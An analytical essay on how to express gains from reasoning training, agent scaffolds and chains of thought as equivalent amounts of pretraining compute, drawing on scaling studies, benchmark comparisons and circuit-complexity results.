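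If reasoning training only elicits abilities the base model already has, its benefit cannot exceed what that model could achieve with many attempts and a perfect way to choose among them. That limit still leaves plenty of room for improvement. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was always more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. On this view, the measured CEG would also shrink if testers got better results from the plain models with better prompts or more attempts.

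If reasoning training creates abilities, that limit disappears, but the CEG need not become infinite. Pass@k compares a trained model with its own base, whereas a CEG compares it with a larger plain model. Even if pass@k suggests that the base lacked an ability, a larger plain model might have gained it through pretraining. An elicited skill can also have a very large CEG if larger plain models are hardly better at it.

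### What more reinforcement learning buys

A single CEG for reasoning training also leaves out how much of it the developer did. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise with reinforcement learning compute C. Their results fit the curve

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the score at the start, A the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B the steepness. For a model with 8 billion weights, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

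The ceiling depends on both the method and the model. Calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, notes that a larger model in the same experiments matched the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. If a ceiling exists, no fixed rate can convert reinforcement learning compute into pretraining compute, because near the ceiling even a huge increase in reinforcement learning compute adds almost nothing.

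Ord nevertheless estimated a rate for the middle of the curve from OpenAI's charts. On AIME, 100 times the inference compute raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. One reason may be that reinforcement learning can provide just one right-or-wrong signal for thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining provides feedback on every token.

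To compare this with pretraining, Ord assumed that 100 times the pretraining compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute, and therefore about 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning then has a CEG of about 2.2. With the exchange rate Jones measured in Hex, 100 times the pretraining compute is worth about 60,000 times the reinforcement learning, and the CEG rises to 2.6. The estimate relies mainly on a few charts from one company, some without numbers on the compute axis. Epoch AI calls the data on this kind of scaling thin.

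Whether a CEG of 2.2 justifies a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning depends on how much compute reinforcement learning already uses. If it uses 1 percent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about 9 percent to total training compute. If the two are equal, as Ord infers from a chart for xAI's Grok 4, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and more pretraining would yield a larger improvement for the same compute if the developer had enough data for it. At Ord's rates, a developer who wants the highest score for a fixed amount of training compute should use about a quarter of it for reinforcement learning.

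Shen and colleagues measured this balance directly in chess, where they could afford to vary both stages. They trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights and ran reinforcement learning from 36 combinations of model and pretraining budget. Their joint scaling law is

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/C_ref),

where N is the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the reinforcement learning compute and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The first term says that a model with lower loss after pretraining also scores higher after reinforcement learning. The second says how many points each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds, and this number grows with T and, more weakly, with N.

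According to the fitted law, the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget, from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million weights to 28 percent for one with 680 million. These shares are close to the quarter implied by Ord's rates, but that may be a coincidence, since the tasks and scales are so different. The best share also depends on the measure. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better use of compute, which fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning helps the first attempt most.

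The law also supports Forethought's argument that the CEG of reasoning training grows with scale. Models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, as long as the test was not too easy for them. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. If so, a CEG measured on a small model would be too low for a large one.

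Predictions are less reliable outside the subject of the training. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but programming and planning scores less reliably. Training on the same mathematics problems also moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on many other tasks. A CEG from a mathematics test may therefore not indicate even whether training helps or hurts on other tasks, where the gain can be above 1 for one model and below 1 for another.

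## Agent scaffolds and their dependence on the model

A scaffold changes the software around a model but not the model's weights. Its benefit depends on the model, sometimes so much that the same scaffold helps one model and hurts another. A scaffold can also combine enhancements that earlier sections treated separately, such as tools, prompts and choosing among attempts, so its CEG depends on which of these the baseline model already had.

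### One run of a coding agent

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the core of Codex, the company's coding agent, as a loop that coordinates the user, the model and the tools. Suppose a user asks such an agent to fix a bug in a Python program. With tools like those in *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026), a run could go as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, some instructions and a list of tools.
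2. The model replies with a request to search the code for a function name. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, a file and a line number, to the conversation.
3. The model asks to read lines 20 to 65 of that file, then asks the scaffold to replace a few of them.
4. The model asks for a test run. If a test fails, the scaffold passes on the error message, and the model can try another change.
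5. When the model replies with a message for the user instead of a tool request, the loop ends.

Researchers call this simple cycle of acting, reading the result and acting again ReAct.

The model keeps no memory between replies, so the scaffold sends the whole history again at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the history is 50,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has received about 1.3 million in total. InfoQ (2026) explains that Codex avoids most of the repeated work with a cache, which reuses computation from earlier steps. The work then grows in proportion to the history's length rather than its square. Small faults in a scaffold can undo this saving. Codex at first listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, so the cache no longer matched the input and the model had to process the same text again.

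A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long runs need context management. Codex condenses the history, while some other scaffolds drop the oldest tool results. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also instruct the model to keep a to-do list during long tasks, which preserves the plan when other details are lost.

### The early estimates for LATS

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which Zhou, Yan and colleagues introduced in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (2023), replaces the single line of steps with a branching search. At each point, the model proposes several actions, the scaffold carries them out, and the model rates the results. The scaffold then continues from the point with the highest priority:

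priority = V + w√(ln N_parent / N),

where V is the average value found from that point so far, N the number of visits to it, N_parent the number of visits to the point before it, and w a weight. The second term favours points that the search has rarely visited. When an attempt fails, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and the scaffold includes the note in later prompts.

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. For each problem, LATS generated five programs in each of eight rounds, ran them against tests the model had written, and submitted the best one. GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 83.8 percent of the problems, compared with 80.1 percent for GPT-4 alone. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is above 10. They estimated that LATS used about 80 times the usual inference compute,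 because it generated 5 × 8 programs and called the model twice for each.

Extra inference compute alone could account for a gain of that size. If the trade-off between inference and training compute is the same as for repeated sampling, using 80 times as much inference compute gives the same improvement as using 9 to 80 times as much training compute.

Zhou and colleagues' scores also suggest that LATS helped the stronger model less. GPT-3.5 scored 46.9 percent with chain-of-thought prompting, about 33 points below GPT-4, which is assumed to have used ten times as much training compute. LATS added 37 points to GPT-3.5's score but only 13 to GPT-4's, which rose to 92.7 percent. The straight-line formula converts these gains into CEGs of about 13 and 2.4, while an S-curve gives about 15 and 6. Both calculations rely on two models and a guess about their compute.

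The estimate of about 400 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, has other problems besides its reliance on a two-point line to get 10^(39/15). The test software reported whether each answer was right, and LATS could make up to 50 attempts. The version behind the estimate, which scored 71 percent, first answered from memory and searched Wikipedia only if that answer was wrong. This is possible only when the correct answer is already known. The version that always searched scored 63 percent, which would give a CEG of about 120. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so its standard error is about 5 points, and on this line 5 points change the CEG by a factor of 2.2.

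Feedback and repeated attempts explain only part of the gain. The best of 50 separate ReAct attempts scored 38 percent, just 6 points more than a single attempt. When Zhou and colleagues removed the model's ratings of partial attempts from LATS, the score fell from 63 to 37 percent. Removing the written notes lowered it only to 58 percent.

### METR's comparisons

In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured how much scaffolds help when an agent gets only one submission. Its 195 tasks came in 12 families, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions using the web. METR left out LATS because that scaffold is designed for agents that can submit several answers and get feedback on each.

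| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | Basic loop with a command line and Python | 5% |
| June 2023 release | The same basic loop | 30% |
| June 2023 release | More tools, better prompts and a reward model | 38% |

METR trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings. At every step, the model rated eight possible actions, and the scaffold carried out the highest-rated one. The last improvement of 8 points was not statistically significant. OpenAI's own post-training had a much larger effect, comparable to replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

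METR did not convert these results into compute. If GPT-4 also took ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's post-training had a CEG of roughly 10 on these tasks. METR's improvements would have a CEG of 10^(8/25), or about 2, with a margin of error that includes 1.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of post-training, because METR spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the base model. But it may understate what a better-equipped team could have added, since METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service. Adding more software around a model does not necessarily make a better agent. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the LangChain library, did noticeably worse than METR's basic loop with the same model.

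METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether commercial scaffolds gave models longer time horizons than other scaffolds did. A model's time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR compared Claude Code with plain ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, METR's own scaffold, one copy of the model generates advice before each step, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals.

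Neither commercial scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, was clearly better than the general-purpose scaffold it was compared with. When METR recalculated the results on random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so even these two general-purpose scaffolds may suit different models.

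The result may be partly due to companies designing their coding agents for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, though no user was present. METR also notes that its set-up for the commercial scaffolds was still rough, and that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5-Codex model might use Codex better than GPT-5 does.

Scaffolds with similar success rates can differ greatly in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that, with the same model, switching scaffolds changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed the share of tasks solved by at most 8 percentage points. A CEG based only on success rates would leave out most of that difference.

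### Larger gaps on other benchmarks

The choice of scaffold affected success more in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026). GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds: ReAct, one that writes a plan and then executes it, and one that divides planning, acting and reviewing among three roles.

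On the harder of two difficulty levels, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. These figures exclude runs stopped by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points for Opus and 10 for Sonnet. On the easier level, the gap for Opus was only 3 points with those runs excluded, so the difficulty of the questions mattered as much as the model.

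Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models Starace tested, gained the most from the two planning scaffolds on the harder questions, contrary to his prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. The three-role scaffold beat ReAct on those questions for the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. These results differ from the pattern for LATS, so stronger models do not consistently gain more or less from scaffolds.

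The scaffolds differed in their tools as well as in planning. ReAct had an interactive web browser, while the other two had a search tool, which may explain some of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and a planning scaffold might add less to a model that already plans at length. The gap between the best and worst of three scores cannot be negative, so noise alone would produce a small gap.

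The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers more benchmarks and records what each run costs. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analysed its results for 18 models. HAL usually runs a model both in a general scaffold, where the model does everything by writing Python code, and in a specialist scaffold built for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialist scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the price of inference at fixed performance, which falls about tenfold a year, so the switch is worth roughly two years of progress.

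That hundredfold saving is a ratio of prices for running agents, so it does not mean that a plain model would need 100 times the training compute. Finding the CEG would require a scaling curve for larger models in the general scaffold. One could also estimate it by converting the saving with an exchange rate between inference and training compute. At the rates for repeated sampling, 100 times as much inference compute is equivalent to between 10 and 100 times as much training compute, but nobody has measured the rate for these agents, and prices include more than compute.

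The ratio also depends on which general scaffold is the baseline. Many scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools. The saving could shrink or disappear against a stronger baseline, which may be why METR found so little difference between scaffolds that all worked reasonably well. Gundlach and colleagues add that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, in which case the saving would not carry over to other work.

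A regression also compared the influence of scaffolds and models. The benchmark and the price of a run together explained about 52 percent of the variation in scores, measured in log-odds. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the fit more than adding the model's identity. This result depends on the range of models in the data. All 18 models were near the frontier when they came out, and including a model as weak as GPT-2 would have made the choice of model look far more important.

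On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the specialist scaffold improved some models but made others less accurate, more expensive or both. A CEG for the GAIA scaffold would therefore be above 1 for some models and below 1 for others. When the scaffold changed, two models picked at random had only a 58 percent chance of keeping the same order.

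### When a scaffold helps

To separate what a scaffold lets a model do from how it presents those options, Xu and colleagues gave three models six sets of tools with nearly the same capabilities. In the simplest set, the model did everything by typing commands. Others added separate tools for searching, viewing and editing, a search tool that accepted ordinary language, or a place to write notes. In another, the model acted only by writing Python. Each model attempted 65 real programming problems ten times with each set.

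The average share of problems solved hardly changed, so the CEG of a better interface would be close to 1 by that measure. Separate tools had more effect on consistency. The chance that nine attempts at the same problem would all succeed rose from 2.0 to 9.4 percent for Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, but only from 26.6 to 28.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 and from 25.2 to 28.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Xu and colleagues think the tools helped by preventing malformed commands and broken edits, which the weaker model made more often.

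The same tools made the two stronger models less efficient by splitting up work that those models would otherwise have combined in one command. Acting through Python cut tokens by 56 percent and steps by 42 percent at similar average success, though it made Qwen3Coder-30B even less consistent. Giving the models a place to write notes had little effect, since they mostly wrote down reasoning they would have produced anyway.

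In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models wrote scaffolds to help weaker ones answer 3,900 questions about what people in a story or scene believe or want. The model writing the scaffold could see the answers to only 5 percent of the questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 49 percent without a scaffold, 76 percent on average with one, and 91 percent with the best. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62 percent without one. The best scaffold's CEG on these questions is therefore at least the ratio of the two models' training compute, which OpenAI has not published.

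That CEG would provide little information about GPT-5.4-mini, because ordinary code and fixed rules answered 86 percent of the questions in the best run. In another run, they answered every question and scored 88 percent. Scaffolds that used code to answer more of the questions generally scored higher. This works for questions with a pattern that a programmer can spell out, such as whether a character saw an object move, but much less well for questions that require the model to interpret a conversation.

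As with distillation, the usual calculation leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model that wrote the scaffolds. But GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68 percent with scaffolds it wrote itself, so much of the improvement did not require a stronger model.

Qian and colleagues found that scaffolds helped most where the model alone had the most room to improve. With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points on average, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76 percent without a scaffold, gained 11. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because Gemini could gain at most 24 points. Measured in log-odds, the ratio between the gains falls from 2.4 to about 1.5. Scaffolds also lowered Gemini's score in 9 of 20 comparisons, each between one builder's scaffold and no scaffold on one of the four tests, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's. Most of these declines were on tests where Gemini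 already did well, so the added rules could fix few mistakes and risked changing many answers that were already right.

### Training a model inside its scaffold

So far, the model has stayed fixed while the scaffold changed. Developers can also run reinforcement learning inside a scaffold, so that the model learns to use its particular tools, prompts and context management. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, did this with a 35-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model in three coding scaffolds, producing a separate trained version for each. They also tested KAT-Coder, a model that another team had post-trained from Qwen3.6. The scores are percentages of real bug reports solved on SWE-bench Verified:

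| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.5 after training in the same scaffold | 68.2 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.6 | 63.4 | 67.4 | 60.6 |
| KAT-Coder | 66.8 | 67.0 | 64.8 |

Before training, Qwen3.5's score varied by up to 6.8 points depending on the scaffold. After training, it varied by at most 3.8 points, because the model gained most in the scaffold where it had started lowest. A developer who measured the scaffolds only before training would overestimate how much the choice matters afterwards.

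KAT-Coder shows why it is hard to divide credit between a scaffold and post-training. Replacing Qwen3.6 in Claude Code with KAT-Coder in OpenHands raises the score from 63.4 to 67.0, a gain of 3.6 points. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 4.0 points and the post-training then subtracts 0.4. If the model changes first, the post-training adds 3.4 points and the scaffold then adds only 0.2. Both calculations are correct, so which change gets most of the credit depends on the order in which they are made. A straight-line CEG has the same problem because it only converts those points into factors of compute.

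These differences are small enough for noise to matter. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Du and colleagues reported results for their own models from the training checkpoints that scored highest on that benchmark, which slightly inflates their gains. They could not determine why KAT-Coder's improvement in Claude Code did not carry over to OpenHands.

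Training inside a scaffold also changes how much inference compute the agent uses. In OpenHands, the average run grew from 47 to 83 steps and from about 44,000 to 91,000 tokens. After training, the model reread files it had edited in 98 percent of runs, up from 74 percent. In Claude Code, runs grew only from 41,000 to 51,000 tokens. The three improvements in the table therefore combine training with different amounts of extra inference.

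Gundlach and colleagues suspect that companies such as Anthropic gain an advantage from developing models and scaffolds together. Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published computational research, but the data cannot show that joint training was the reason. Other evidence for this advantage is weak. METR found no clear benefit from Claude Code for Opus 4.5. Qian and colleagues found that models wrote scaffolds only 1.3 percentage points better on average in their own company's coding software than in a neutral alternative, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

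Joint training also makes it unclear which model should be the baseline for a CEG. If a developer trains a model to rely on a scaffold and then removes the scaffold for the baseline, the model may do worse than one that never had it, which would make the scaffold's CEG too high. Adding the scaffold to a model trained without it can make the CEG too low, because that model has not learned to use it. A controlled comparison would train the same base model with and without the scaffold, test each version with and without it, and repeat this with larger base models to obtain the scaling curves. Du and colleagues ran part of this comparison at one model size. Their results show that the effects interact, but expressing them as training compute would require results from larger models.

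## Gains that may have no training-compute equivalent

To calculate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), researchers need C′, the training compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one. Some enhancements may have no C′, because the task depends on information or equipment that a plain model lacks, or takes more consecutive steps than a network can perform before it answers. For other enhancements, researchers can calculate C′, but there is too little text for a training run of that size.

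### Missing information and access

No amount of pretraining lets a model report yesterday's news, quote a private file it has never seen or operate a laboratory robot it has no connection to. Training a new model after the news broke would help, but only because its data would be newer. Davidson and colleagues call the CEG meaningless when no plain model could do the task. They therefore give no estimate for agents such as Voyager, which plays Minecraft by writing small programs and storing them for reuse.

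The usual formula does not identify such cases. For example, plain models trained with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP might score 24, 25 and 26 percent by guessing on a four-option quiz about yesterday's news. A straight line through those scores would rise by one point for each tenfold increase in compute. If a search tool raised the middle model's score to 80 percent, the tool's CEG would be 10^55. If the guesses had produced the opposite order of scores, it would be 10^−55, so both numbers reflect only luck in the plain models' scores.

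The problem is harder to notice on mixed benchmarks. Suppose a fifth of the questions on an open-ended test require current information. Plain models then level off at 80 percent, so a C′ exists for an enhanced score of 75 percent but not for one of 85 percent. A researcher who fits an S-curve that rises to 100 percent will still get a finite CEG for both scores.

Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents that have the same access, or choosing tests that plain models can also attempt, such as HumanEval's programming problems. Either choice makes the CEG meaningful again by narrowing what it measures. If both agents have web browsers, for example, the CEG measures how well each uses the browser but not the value of having one.

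Looking things up does not always give a model information that was missing from its training data. Fang and colleagues, for example, tested models that searched their own pretraining data. More pretraining could plausibly have taught these models more of what that data contains, so a C′ makes sense in this case.

### Consecutive steps in a single pass

A transformer processes its input in layers. Within a layer, the network works on all the tokens at once, using the results of the layer below. A model with 32 layers therefore performs 32 rounds of computation before it produces its next token, however long the question is. A longer question requires more work in each round.

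Complexity theorists study computation of this kind with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1, so its circuits can count.

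Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a TC⁰ circuit can reproduce one pass through a transformer if the number of layers is fixed and arithmetic precision grows only logarithmically with input length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) later proved a tighter limit for fixed-precision arithmetic in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Such a transformer stays within AC⁰, so on long enough inputs it cannot tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even. These limits hold for any weights, so no amount of training can remove them.

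Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them. Anyone can find the final order by following the instructions one at a time. A parallel computer can find it faster by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, so that 1,000 instructions become 500, then 250, until one is left after ten rounds. Longer lists need more rounds, but a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of them. Most complexity theorists believe that no better method would bring this problem into TC⁰, though nobody has proved it.

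### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought gets around the limit because the model reads the tokens it has already written before producing the next one, so each step can apply all the layers again to earlier results. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a chain of T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates, however deep. For each token, the model looks up the values that feed one gate, computes the gate's output and writes it down.

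Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the length of the chain. For an input of n tokens:

| Tokens in the chain | What a fixed-depth transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, which covers the five cups |
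| About n² | Decide whether a path of one-way links joins two points |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results concern what a transformer could do with some set of weights, which training may not find. Li and colleagues checked the theory by training small transformers on the cups problem, with the running arrangement as the chain of thought. Models with the chain solved the problem, while accuracy without it mostly stayed around 20 percent, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. On a repeated-squaring problem, a single layer was enough once the model could write down its intermediate results.

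*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory from perfect solutions to average scores. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any constant-depth circuit can reach on it. For a version of the cups problem, the ceiling on long inputs is no better than guessing. Small transformers trained with a chain solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 instructions, but their accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers erased the chain just before the answer. Models trained without a chain did well on short lists, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Models with more layers could handle longer lists before this happened.

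He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. Accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition problems, fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did no harm, but shuffling its tokens was as damaging as erasing it. The content of the chain clearly matters to these models, but a larger plain model might still be able to solve the problems without one. Nobody knows the ceiling for plain models on competition mathematics, and a model trained to rely on a chain may do unusually badly without it. When Boizard and colleagues trained models to answer mathematics problems directly, scores rose steadily with model size.

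### A scaffold that searches a graph

Like a chain of thought, a scaffold can supply consecutive steps, which it does by calling the model repeatedly. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) uses a deliberately simple example to prove that this can matter. The task is to decide whether a path leads from a start point to a target in a directed graph, which is a network of points joined by one-way links. The model in the scaffold can only answer whether one given point links directly to another. It does this by looking up a single entry in a table, which even an AC⁰ circuit can do.

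The scaffold does the rest:

1. It marks the start point as visited and makes it the frontier.
2. For every point on the frontier and every point not yet visited, it asks the model whether a link joins them.
3. The newly reached points become the next frontier, and the scaffold marks them as visited.
4. When a round reaches nothing new, the scaffold stops and answers yes if it has visited the target.

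For a graph with N points, this takes at most N² questions. A graph with 1,000 points needs at most a million questions, and about 3,000 bits of memory outside the model.

Gai and colleagues then ask whether a single model, called the student, could answer from the whole table of links. The student has a fixed number of layers and may write a chain of at most c log₂(n + 1) tokens, where n is the length of the input and c is any constant. For 1,000 points, the table has a million entries, so if c is 1, the chain can have at most about 20 tokens.

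The proof that no such student can succeed on every graph assumes that the class NL is not contained in TC⁰. NL consists of the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess its way and needs only one successful sequence of guesses. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that such a student exists.
2. Short chains are few enough to list. With two symbols and 20 tokens, there are about a million, and in general the number grows only as a power of n.
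3. A circuit can check all of them in parallel. For each chain, it tests whether every token is the one the student would have written and whether the final answer is yes. This adds only two levels to the depth, so the path problem is in TC⁰.
4. A constant-depth circuit can turn any problem in NL into a path problem, by treating the possible states of the computer as points and its legal moves as links.
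5. Every problem in NL would then be in TC⁰, which contradicts the assumption.

The assumption is a widely believed conjecture. If it is true, making the student wider or training it longer cannot help, as long as the number of layers stays fixed and the width grows no faster than a power of n.

The theorem's result depends mostly on the scaffold's program, which keeps the records and chooses every question. A two-line lookup function could replace the model without changing the result.

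### Training students on a scaffold's transcripts

Gai and colleagues also tested whether student models could learn from transcripts of a model working in a scaffold. They began with transformers of about 680,000 weights on two tasks, completing strings of nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. The scaffolds let the model backtrack or search through possible moves. Students of the same size as the scaffolded model never matched it, even with more transcripts, longer training or a different mixture of data.

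Larger students came closer, and on Sokoban the largest overtook the backtracking scaffold. With A* search, which explores the most promising positions first, the gap shrank from 65 to 13 points. A simpler scaffold, which deleted the last four brackets whenever a checker found a mistake, was easier to imitate. With a perfect checker, it scored 99.6 percent on the usual mixture of brackets, and the best student scored 97.0. But on an unfamiliar mixture, the scores were 87.3 and 68.0.

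Longer chains of thought also helped, but only when they were almost complete. Gai and colleagues trained models to write out a fixed number of the steps before answering arithmetic expressions with 20 operations. Accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 steps, where it matched the accuracy of a scaffold that checked every step against the correct solution.

The most realistic experiment used Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. The scaffold arranges its calls in a tree, where the model writes independent solutions at the bottom and combines several of them into a new one at each higher level. The model solved about 31 percent of the problems alone and 43.6 percent with the scaffold, which used 85 calls. Student models of the same size, trained to write out the whole process in one answer, levelled off near 36 percent, about two-fifths of the scaffold's gain. Training more of their weights added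 little, but a student with 4 billion weights scored higher than the scaffold.

If both Qwen models had the same number of pretraining tokens, the larger one used about 2.4 times as much compute. That would put the scaffold's CEG below 2.4, at least against a baseline that may also be trained on the transcripts. But Gai and colleagues do not state which tree the larger student was trained on, and several of their other training comparisons used a tree with only four calls. At the exchange rates for repeated sampling, four calls are worth about 2 to 2.5 times the training compute, and 85 calls are worth about 9 to 19 times. They also give no score for the 4-billion-weight model before it was trained on the transcripts, so the transcripts may have contributed little to its performance.

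The theorem is only one possible explanation for why same-size students fell short. It concerns graphs of unlimited size, while the puzzles had 25 squares and the bracket strings 64 symbols. Students trained from scratch on transcripts did worse than models trained on ordinary solutions, which suggests that the transcripts were hard to learn from. Most of the larger students in the Sokoban and bracket tests were both deeper and wider, but the theorem predicts that only depth should matter in the long run. Some student sizes differed only in depth or only in width, but Gai and colleagues did not analyse the two effects separately.

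A model can also fail to absorb a scaffold because the transcripts are too long. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-weight model trained specifically to write mathematical proofs, showed no clear improvement with trees of five to seven calls. It did improve with a tree of 40 calls, but a full transcript ran to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what the model can read at once.

### How large a plain network would have to be

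One reading of the theorem is that a scaffold adds a new kind of ability, because the search program works for any number of points and no network of fixed depth does. On that reading, C′ is infinite. The other reading is that scale can provide the same advantage as a scaffold. The questions in any actual test have a maximum length, and some network can correctly answer every question up to that length.

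The existence of such a network means little if it has to memorise. A graph with ten points has 90 possible links and so about 10^27 possible versions. What matters is how fast an efficient network has to grow. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, both for the cups and for paths in a graph. To find paths, one round identifies all pairs of points joined by at most two links, the next all pairs joined by at most four, and so on. Their design needs

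layers = 18 + 2 log₂ N

for N points, with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion.

Those numbers understate the task's difficulty. The design also needs N³ blank tokens as working space, one for each combination of a start, a middle and an end. That is 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion points. Merrill and Sabharwal chose the weights by hand, and pretraining on text might never produce them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) summarises other research, which found that leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs but that transformers had more trouble learning the task as graphs grew.

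For the cups, Merrill and Sabharwal measured what training does find. They trained transformers on 100 million lists of instructions and recorded the longest list that each could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy. With the width fixed, the results fit

layers = 4.8 log₂(length) − 15.8,

so each additional five layers or so doubled the length. Going from 6 to 24 layers raised it from about 23 instructions to about 310. With the depth fixed at 6 layers, doubling the width added only about seven instructions.

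This allows a rough calculation of what C′ would be. Suppose that developers increase depth and width in proportion. The number of weights then grows with the cube of the depth, and compute-optimal training compute grows with the square of the number of weights, or the sixth power of the depth. Doubling the number of layers therefore takes 64 times the compute. Starting from a model with 24 layers and extending the fitted line well beyond the data gives:

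| Instructions to follow | Layers needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 310 | 24 | 1× |
| 10,000 | 48 | 64× |
| 1,000,000 | 80 | about 1,400× |
| 1,000,000,000 | 128 | about 23,000× |

A chain of thought that lets the 24-layer model follow 10,000 instructions would have a CEG of about 64 on lists of that length. The gain grows slowly as lists get longer. It is finite for any list and approaches infinity only as list length increases without limit.

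Merrill and Sabharwal note that logarithmic depth is probably not enough for some other problems, such as solving systems of linear equations or working out the output of an arbitrary circuit. If a problem needed one layer for every step, a task of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 layers and, by the same scaling, about 5 billion times the compute of the 24-layer model. No developer could train such a model, so for a task like that it makes no practical difference whether C′ is very large or infinite.

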